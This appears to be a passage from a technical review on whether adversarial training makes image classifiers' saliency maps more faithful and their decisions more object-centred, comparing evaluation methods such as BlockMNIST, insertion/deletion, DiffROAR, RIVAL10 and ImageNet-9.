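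Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test pictures correctly so, unlike on ImageNet, differences in accuracy do not complicate this comparison. Setting every pixel of the uninformative block to zero changed almost none of the predictions, so the networks' labels depended on the digit alone.

The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted the digit and almost disappeared from the square. This held for a ResNet-18 trained with an l2 bound of 2, for a simpler fully connected network trained with an l2 bound of 4, and for l-infinity training with a bound of 0.15 on pictures of 3s and 7s. A version with all ten digits gave the same result.

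Shah and colleagues call the standard networks' behaviour feature leakage. They hypothesise that the gradient highlights places where a digit appears in other pictures, as well as where it appears in this one. To test this, they trained standard networks on pictures with the digit always at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and almost none of the square. They also ruled out leftover randomness from the initial weights as the cause, because the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

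Leakage can accurately reflect what the network is sensitive to without showing what the reader wants to know. If a few strokes of a 1 appeared in the uninformative block, a standard network's score might well change, and the gradient measures this sensitivity. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect is intuitive in hindsight, but object that people use attribution maps to find the parts of a picture responsible for its label, and would wrongly conclude that the block was one of them.

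The BlockMNIST results also bear on whether smoothing explains the advantage of robust gradients. In standard networks, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, still highlighted the uninformative block at all three noise levels tested, so averaging over noise was no substitute for adversarial training here. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time, also highlighted that block. In l2-robust networks, the only one of these methods that did so was layer-wise relevance propagation, on the ResNet-18.

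If someone drew a box around the digit, the robust network's map would overlap it far more than the other network's map, although both networks label the picture by its digit. An overlap score can therefore rise because the map is more accurate, without any change in what the model relies on. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju found a similar contrast in 2023, with l2 training and the letter "A" in place of the square. Results may differ for photographs, whose backgrounds are often informative.

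### What the theorem proves

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input consists of $d$ blocks. One block $j$, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal $y u^*$, where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1) and $u^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block also contains noise $g_i$ of length at most 1, scaled by $\eta$:

$$x = (\eta g_1,\; \dots,\; y u^* + \eta g_j,\; \dots,\; \eta g_d)$$

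The second half never contains a signal. The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width and noise with $\eta < 1/(10d)$. It states that there is a maximum-margin classifier, one that keeps its lowest score for the correct label as high as possible, whose loss gradient satisfies

$$\|\nabla_{x_i} L\| = c > 0 \;\text{ for } i \le d/2, \qquad \|\nabla_{x_i} L\| = 0 \;\text{ for } i > d/2$$

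The gradient correctly ignores the blocks that never matter, but gives equal weight to every block that could have held the signal.

A small example shows why. Each picture has ten blocks of one number each and no noise, so a picture with label +1 might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). A classifier can get every label right by adding the first five numbers and taking the sign. Its gradient is 1 at each of those five positions for every picture, so only 20% of the attribution falls on the number that decided the label. Multiplying the gradient by the input would correct the map here, because the other four numbers are zero. In BlockMNIST the uninformative block is not blank, which may be why integrated gradients still assigned attribution to it.

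The same case suggests why adversarial training helps. The adding classifier is fragile because an l-infinity attack of size 0.2 can lower all five numbers and bring their sum to zero. A classifier that ignores numbers smaller than 0.5 in size withstands every l-infinity attack below 0.5. Small changes to the four zeros don't affect it, so its gradient falls only on the number with the signal. Shah and colleagues adversarially trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on these data, using an l-infinity bound of 0.35. Its gradients singled out the number with the signal, while a standard network's gradients spread evenly over all five.

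For robust training, the paper only conjectures the classifier's form, in which each unit responds to a single number once that number is large enough. It proves that a classifier of this form has a gradient confined to the signal. For standard training, the theorem shows that one maximum-margin classifier leaks, not that all of them do, and it applies to training only if gradient descent converges. Its assumptions exclude deep networks and photographs.

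### Insertion and deletion

Retraining networks for every setting is expensive, so most studies of faithfulness test the original network directly. Deletion sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero in steps and records the probability that the network gives the class after each step. Insertion starts from a blank picture and restores the pixels in the same order. If $p_t$ is the probability after step $t$ of $T$, each score is the area under the resulting curve, or approximately

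$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

A faithful map should have a low deletion score, because the probability falls sharply once the important pixels are removed, and a high insertion score, because the probability recovers quickly as they are added back. Nourelahi and colleagues changed 448 pixels at each step, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture takes 112 steps.

Standard networks scored better on insertion, but robust networks scored better on deletion. This held for gradient-based, activation-based and perturbation-based maps (p < 0.002), whereas overlap with boxes had improved only for gradient-based maps. Because the insertion and deletion differences appeared for every method, including those whose maps look nearly the same for both networks, they probably come from something other than the maps.

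Nourelahi and colleagues trace it to confidence, the probability that a network gives its answer. Robust networks are much less confident, even on pictures that both versions label correctly:

| Architecture | Mean confidence, standard | Mean confidence, robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

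Suppose the standard and robust ResNet-50 had identical maps, and that deleting pixels cut each network's probability to 30% of its starting value on average. The deletion scores would be 0.27 for the standard network and 0.17 for the robust one, so the robust network would seem more faithful. If insertion restored 60% of the starting value on average, the scores would be 0.53 and 0.34, and the standard network would seem more faithful. Neither comparison would measure the quality of the maps, because the scores would differ only through the networks' starting probabilities.

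The measurements fit this account. The rank correlation between mean confidence and mean deletion score was 0.88 across networks, and the correlation across single pictures was 0.78. The two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp withstood attacks in this study but were as confident as the standard network, and their deletion scores were similar to its score. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare models whose confidence differs.

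Dividing each curve by its starting probability would fix the example but not the general problem, because the same change in class scores can change the probability by different proportions. With two classes, a network that scores the right class 4 points above the other gives the right class a probability of 0.98. Cutting that lead by 2 points lowers the probability to 0.88, a fall of about 10%. If the lead is only 1 point, the same cut lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27, a fall of 63%. A less confident network can therefore seem to depend more on the deleted pixels even when deletion changes its scores by the same amount.

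Apart from the problem with confidence, these tests also give conflicting results for maps from a single network. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) ranked six attribution methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They measured accuracy instead of probability and divided it by the accuracy for a random ranking. For a standard ResNet-18, integrated gradients came first on deletion and last on insertion, and Grad-CAM did the reverse. The rank correlation between the two orderings is −0.83.

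### Objections to removing pixels

Both tests feed the network unfamiliar images, as do the methods that make maps by hiding parts of a picture. Scattered blank pixels create sharp contrasts throughout these images, which could explain why the two scores disagree. With a noisy map, the tests delete or restore scattered pixels. Deleting them damages the whole picture quickly, but the restored pixels are hard to recognise. With a smooth map, the tests delete or restore whole patches, which damages the picture more slowly but makes the restored parts easier to recognise. Nourelahi and colleagues add that blank pixels can themselves mean something, such as darkness around a lit match.

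Robust and standard networks may also react differently to such pictures, whatever their maps highlight. When Shah and colleagues ran DiffROAR without retraining, the result depended on the architecture. Standard ResNets still failed the test and robust ones passed, but both standard and robust fully connected networks passed.

Retraining makes the altered pictures familiar, but it replaces the network under study. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) objects to ROAR and DiffROAR on this ground, because a poor score might be due to the new network rather than the map. Shah and colleagues reply that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features, and that their results held when they changed the retraining settings and the values used to fill the removed pixels. They acknowledge that the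 assumption of similar features remains the main weakness of their method, and offer BlockMNIST as confirmation because it doesn't need retraining.

For robust models in particular, part of a high DiffROAR score might also reflect how well the map outlines the object, which is close to plausibility again. If a robust gradient follows the outline of a bird, keeping only its top pixels leaves a bird-shaped pattern. A new network could learn to recognise that shape even if the pixel values carried no useful information. Setting all the surviving pixels to the same value and retraining would show how much accuracy the shape alone provides.

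ROAR-type tests also fail when the evidence is redundant. Shah and colleagues give the example of pictures in which every pixel is positive for one label and negative for the other. Every pixel then indicates the label equally well, so no ranking of pixels can beat a random one, however faithfully it describes a particular network.

Nielsen and colleagues propose EvalAttAI, one of two alternatives that avoid retraining. They repeatedly add a scaled copy of the map $a$ to the picture, $x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a$, and treat a steeper loss of accuracy as a sign of a more faithful map. They found no general advantage for robust networks across one collection of photographs and three of medical images. But their robust ResNet-18 was trained with random noise, not attacks, so the result does not cover adversarial training. The test would also suit adversarially trained networks badly, because pushing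 a picture along its gradient resembles the attacks they have learned to resist.

ROAD is another test that, without retraining the network, limits how unnatural the altered pictures become. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports ROAD scores for l-infinity adversarial training, using 1,000 pictures per dataset, all labelled correctly by every network. A higher score means that accuracy falls faster as the top-ranked pixels are removed.

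| Pictures | l-infinity bound | Plain gradient, standard | Plain gradient, robust | Integrated gradients, standard | Integrated gradients, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette | 1/255 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Plain gradients hardly improved, whereas they had gained a lot on DiffROAR. Integrated gradients improved on two of the three collections. The bound for Imagenette was very small, and the network trained with it classified only 12.2% of attacked pictures correctly, so that row is little evidence about the effects of stronger training. Every network starts at 100% accuracy on these pictures, which removes the most obvious effect of confidence on the scores. But a network that is less sure of its answers may still lose accuracy faster no matter which pixels disappear, and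 only a random ranking for each network would reveal this. The table is therefore weak evidence, at best, that l-infinity training makes gradient maps more faithful.

The same study measured the ratio of the change in a map to the change in the network's output. Adversarial training increased this ratio on all three collections for both methods, for example from 11.03 to 13.12 for plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST. A map that shifts while the output barely changes is hard to interpret as an explanation of that output. However, robust networks' outputs change less, which raises the ratio even if their maps are no less steady. When the study compared maps before and after adding random noise to the picture, the robust networks' maps were more stable.

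### Planted features

A planted feature avoids both objections, because the researcher knows what the network uses and need not retrain it. Yang and colleagues plant a backdoor by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training pictures and giving those pictures a false label. The trained network then assigns that label whenever a picture contains the trigger. They compute a map for a picture with the trigger and replace the highly ranked pixels with those from the clean version. A faithful map should rank the trigger's pixels highly, so replacing them should remove its effect. The replacement pixels come from a real photograph, which keeps the picture close to natural.

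No backdoor benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare adversarially trained networks with standard ones. The nearest equivalent is Gong and colleagues' 2024 test with artificial images, in which the robust network's maps highlighted the distinguishing region more precisely.

Such a benchmark would need a trigger that both networks learn equally well. A faint trigger might work on the standard network but fail on the robust one, because an attack within the bound could erase it. A bright patch that exceeds the bound should work on both. Placing the patch in the background would make the test harder, because a map that only traced the main object would miss the pixels that determined the label.

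## Tests that alter the object or the background

Researchers can also test what a classifier relies on without an attribution map by changing either the object or the background and recording how often the classifier still gives the right label. In two 2022 studies, changing the background usually lowered accuracy more for robust models than for standard ones, especially after l2 training. A 2025 comparison found almost no difference.

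### Noise on the object or its surroundings

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a dataset for such tests. It contains 26,484 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, merged into ten broader ones such as "ship", "bird" and "deer". Paid workers outlined the object in each photograph, along with any of 18 attributes it showed, such as wings, wheels or floppy ears.

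The test adds random noise either to the object or to everything around it. If a classifier relies mainly on the object, noise there should do more damage. Moayeri and colleagues used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 30/255 to 210/255, and ten trials per picture at each level. With $a_{fg}$ as the accuracy when the noise is on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ as the accuracy when it is on the background, and $\bar a$ as the average of the two, they define relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) as

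$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap a model with the same average accuracy could have, so RFS runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean the model depends more on the object. Suppose a model labels 80% of pictures correctly with noise on the background and 60% with noise on the object. Its average is 70%, which allows a gap of at most 60 points (100% against 40%), so its RFS is 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. A model with accuracies of 50% and 30% has the same 20-point gap, but its average of 40% allows a gap of up to 80 points, so its RFS is 0.25.

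The RFS is scaled as if accuracy could fall to zero, but guessing among ten classes is right about 10% of the time. Suppose a model is reduced to guessing by noise on the object and is 30% accurate with noise on the background. Its RFS is only 0.50, even though the gap between the two accuracies is about as large as it can be when they average 20%. The score is therefore less reliable for comparing models when noise leaves one of them close to guessing.

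Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer on each network for the ten classes. Their main robust models were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 trained with l2 PGD and a bound of 3.0. These classified 91.8% and 93.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.5% and 99.1% for the standard versions.

The robust ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, far below that of the standard ResNets. Two more robust networks, trained with an l2 bound of 1.0, also scored much lower than standard ones. Because the same noise level disturbs a large region more in total than a small one, Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with noise of equal l2 length in both regions and found nearly identical trends. When they replaced the background with plain grey, the robust ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy, along with one trained by SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled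 pictures.

The study included no adversarially trained transformers, so it cannot show whether adversarial training affects them the same way. Standard transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets under weak noise. As the noise got stronger, the transformers' RFS rose, while the ResNets' RFS stayed about the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can change how much they use each region when one is corrupted. Transformers were also the only networks that still had high accuracy when their final layer was replaced with one trained on pictures with grey backgrounds.

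The results also depended heavily on the object's class. For pictures of ships and birds, several kinds of network were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the object, and their maps sometimes highlighted water, coasts or branches. An average over ten classes may therefore not hold for a different set of classes.

Moayeri and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps with object outlines, calculating IoU from all pixels with values of at least 0.5. The average IoU was similar for all the models, despite large differences in RFS. Four other overlap scores did not separate the models consistently either, and the robust ResNets, which had the lowest RFS, were among the networks with high overlap. So on the same pictures and networks, a good match between map and object did not mean that the network depended more on the object. The comparison did not include pixel gradients,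 the maps that adversarial training improves most.

### Swapped backgrounds

Noise makes a picture look unnatural. Another option is to cut out the object and paste it onto a different photograph. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle". In the Mixed-Same version, each new background comes from another picture of the same class, while in Mixed-Rand it comes from a picture of a randomly chosen class. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain rough edges from the cutting, so the subtraction largely removes their effect. A standard ResNet-50 scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points.

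Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, measured the gap in 20 of the robust networks that Salman and colleagues released. These were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five l2 bounds, from 0.25 to 5, and five l-infinity bounds, from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The background matches the bird's habitat in 95% of training images but only half of test images. For this dataset, the gap is the difference in accuracy between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

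| Test | l2-trained networks with a larger gap than the standard network | l-infinity-trained networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The l-infinity results are about what one would expect if l-infinity training made no difference. The l2 results are harder to explain by chance. If each comparison were a coin toss, at least nine of ten would go in the observed direction only about 1% of the time. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because several robust networks share one standard baseline. The gaps also grew almost steadily with $\epsilon$. The gap was 18.9% of Mixed-Same accuracy for the ResNet-50 trained with an l2 bound of 5 and 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

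ImageNet-9 tests the original classifiers more directly than Waterbirds does, because Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi only translated each network's ImageNet labels into the nine broad classes. For Waterbirds, they trained a new final layer on data in which the background strongly predicts the class. The Waterbirds result therefore shows which of a network's features the new layer uses, and the original classifier may have used different ones.

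In the same study, RFS on RIVAL10 fell after both l2 and l-infinity training. Salient ImageNet-1M keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes and marks the relevant regions of the pictures. A similar noise test on it showed a decline after l2 training but not l-infinity training. Five other architectures trained with an l2 bound of 3.0 showed the same pattern as the ResNets. In wider ResNet-50s, the largest l2 bound increased the ImageNet-9 gap by half, but some l-infinity-trained versions seemed to rely on the background less than the standard model.

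Robust networks also did worse on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in people's homes, than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. They showed no such shortfall on ImageNet pictures with added noise or blur, which affect the object and the background equally. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi conclude that unfamiliar backgrounds caused the ObjectNet result. But ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, so changes in the objects' appearance may be partly responsible.

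Lower accuracy could also explain the larger gaps. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to depend less on backgrounds, and adversarial training makes networks less accurate. Their small standard network, MobileNet-v3, had 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet and a background gap of 13.6 points. That gap is 19.5% of its Mixed-Same accuracy, slightly more than for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest l2 bound, which had only 56% accuracy on ImageNet. But accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because larger background gaps were much more common among the l2-trained networks even though l-infinity training reduced accuracy about as much.

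### Why l2 training might favour backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi explain the difference between the norms with a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of features. The core features determine the answer. The spurious ones, such as the background, are only correlated with it. If $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\sigma_\theta^2$ the model's ordinary mean squared error, the average error under the worst attack of size $\epsilon$ is

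$$L(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

with $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. For an l2 attack, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the Euclidean length of the weights. For an l-infinity attack, it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a picture of a cow has one object feature and one background feature, both equal to 1, and the model should output 1. It can use the object alone, with weights (1, 0), or both features, with weights (0.5, 0.5). An l2 attack of size 0.2 can shift the output by 0.20 in the first case but only by 0.14 in the second, because the attack has to split its perturbation between two features. L2 training therefore rewards the model for using the background as well.

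An l-infinity attack can change every feature by the full amount at once, so it shifts the output by 0.20 with or without the background, and adding the background brings no benefit. But if the background feature equals 3 instead of 1, a weight of 1/3 is enough, and the attack can shift the output by only 0.07. In simulations with five features, l-infinity training increased reliance on the spurious features only when they were larger in scale than the core features, while l2 training increased it regardless of scale.

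They also tested the reverse, whether a spurious cue makes a standard network harder to attack. They gave CIFAR-10 pictures a red or green tint correlated with the label and trained ResNet-18 networks on them in the standard way. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures kept the tint. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on unattacked pictures. A large, uniform cue can thus help a network withstand attacks even when the cue is unrelated to the object.

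The theory treats core and spurious features as entirely separate, but a tint that also colours the object would not be separate from the core features. The theory can explain why an l-infinity-trained model would ignore a background feature, but not why some of the wider ResNets depended on backgrounds less than the standard network. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) suggests when this lower dependence might occur. Wang, Pan and Wang trained linear classifiers on artificial data with one core feature and one spurious feature, then tested them on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

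Training with small l-infinity perturbations often improved accuracy on this test when the spurious feature was only moderately correlated with the label. It could also improve accuracy when the correlation was very strong, if the core feature separated the two classes more clearly than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly, both l2 and l-infinity perturbations reduced accuracy. The effect of l-infinity training may therefore depend on the dataset, which would fit the mixed results on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. Wang, Pan and Wang did not test photographs, where it is hard to measure how clearly each feature separates the classes.

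### The objection to the RIVAL10 result

Santos and colleagues found that their robust networks put relatively more attribution inside hand-drawn object masks, and they acknowledge that the RIVAL10 result might seem to contradict this. They object that Moayeri and colleagues gave no uncertainty estimates for their main comparison of noise in the two regions and seem to have tried fewer settings for the robust ResNets.

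The objection is reasonable, though differences between training runs are probably a greater concern than chance in the selection of pictures. The main comparison had only two robust networks, each trained once with the same l2 bound. With about 5,300 test pictures, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of only roughly 0.7 points.

The second 2022 study largely addresses the point about settings because it covers ten kinds of adversarial training for each of two architectures. RFS fell as the l2 bound grew, and such a steady trend is unlikely to come from random differences between networks. However, the study has only one network for each setting, and it is not an independent replication because Moayeri and Feizi worked on both papers.

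The two sides may not disagree. Santos and colleagues probably used l-infinity training, for which the evidence of greater background reliance is much weaker. They also measured where the attribution falls, whereas the RIVAL10 test measures how much accuracy drops. They trained networks on RIVAL10 and could have used its outlines to compare the two measures on the same networks, but they scored overlap with objects only on STL-10 pictures.

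### A broader comparison from 2025

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, came closer to an independent check. They tested 326 publicly available networks, including 11 adversarially trained ones that they compared with standard versions of the same networks. They based their measure of object focus on how much accuracy a network loses when pictures get backgrounds from other classes, much as in ImageNet-9. They also measured shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture suggests a different class.

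| Average over 11 pairs | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Object focus | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Robust networks depended slightly more on the background, but the difference was not statistically significant. The large gaps reported in 2022 therefore do not seem to be typical of adversarially trained networks. The result doesn't overturn the findings for l2 training, because the averages combine both norms, and a group trained mostly with l-infinity would be expected to show little change. The networks were also larger and more accurate on average than the ResNets in the 2022 work. Across all 326 networks, more accurate ones tended to have better object focus, as Xiao and colleagues had found with fewer networks.

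The result does not support the opposite view either, that adversarial training makes a network concentrate on the object. Xiao and colleagues had already reported that adversarial training did not help reduce the background gap, while training on pictures with random backgrounds nearly eliminated it. *Corner Cases* (2025), a paper on how object size and position affect ImageNet classifiers, describes earlier work with a similar finding. That work ranked ImageNet pictures by the misleading cues they contain and found that a network's reliance on such cues depended more on its training data than on its training method.

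### Shape and texture

Robust networks rely more on shape than standard ones do. Santos and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Zhang and Zhu in which distorting the texture of pictures affected adversarially trained networks less than standard ones, apparently because the robust networks used shapes and contours. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that robust networks beat standard ones on silhouettes and on pictures with altered textures. Hesse and colleagues found that shape bias increased from 0.29 to 0.72.

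Greater shape bias does not establish that these networks rely more on the object, even though people recognise objects largely by shape. A typical test of shape bias shows the network an image such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The test can establish whether the network classifies by outline or by surface, but both belong to the object. Outlines can also belong to the background. A network that classifies ships could stop using the ripples of the water and the paint on the hull, and start using the line of the coast. Its shape bias would increase, although it would depend on the background as much as before.

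Silhouette tests show that robust networks can recognise an object by its outline when the picture contains little else, but they don't show how much those networks use the background of an ordinary photograph. They also give robust networks an advantage by removing the textures on which standard networks depend. A grey background leaves the object's texture intact, and in that test the robust ResNets were among the worst. Hesse and colleagues also found that adversarial training more than doubled shape bias without improving object focus.

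### How object-centred maps and background reliance can coexist

Differences in network or norm do not fully explain the conflict between maps and behaviour. In 2021, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta scored gradient maps against bounding boxes and found better overlap in a ResNet-50 trained with an l2 bound of 3.0. Moayeri and colleagues found a lower RFS in a network with the same architecture, norm and bound.

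One possible reason is that the changes are large, and large changes can affect the output even where the gradient is close to zero. In the RIVAL10 study, the noise of equal l2 length had lengths between 25 and 200, about 8 to 67 times the training bound of 3.0. Replacing a whole background is also a large change.

For example, suppose a classifier's score for "cow" is the sum of the object's value, $o$, and a background part that depends on the picture's greenness, which ranges from 0 to 1. The background part is 0 when greenness is below 0.4, 3 when it is above 0.6, and rises steadily in between. In a picture with $o = 1$ and greenness 0.9, the gradient is 1 for the object and 0 for the background, so the saliency map lies entirely on the object. But removing the object lowers the score by only 1, while moving it to a beach with greenness 0.1 lowers the score by 3.

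Adversarial training would not penalize this, because an attack that changes greenness by 0.2 does not affect the score. It may even encourage such responses, since a cue is hard to attack when small changes to it in typical pictures leave the score unchanged. The same could happen with cues from the object, so the example shows only that the two findings are compatible, not that real robust networks work this way.

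Robust networks may also tolerate noise differently. The 2020 study of shape and simplicity biases reports that adversarial training produces smoother filters, which block noise in individual pixels. Noise can also hide an animal's fur but leave its outline visible, so it may do more harm to a network that relies on texture than to one that relies on shape. Suppose a standard and a robust network are both 80% accurate with noise on the background, but 50% and 70% accurate, respectively, with noise on the object. The standard network's RFS is 0.43 and the robust one's is 0.20, even though they are equally accurate when the background is noisy.

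This could explain part of the RIVAL10 result but not the results of the tests with grey or swapped backgrounds, which leave the object unchanged. These tests provide the stronger evidence that l2-trained ResNets rely more on the background.

In Wang, Fredrikson and Datta's tests, the gradient maps of standard networks matched the boxes about as well as random maps would. A robust network's map can therefore match them much better, even if the robust network depends more on the background. DiffROAR does not settle the matter either, because background pixels can also carry information about the label.

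RIVAL10 has an outline for every object, so a researcher could test this directly by measuring how much each released ResNet's pixel gradients overlap the outlined objects and comparing that with the accuracy it loses when backgrounds are swapped. Fading each background into another would also show whether robust networks resist small background changes but react more strongly than standard networks to large ones.
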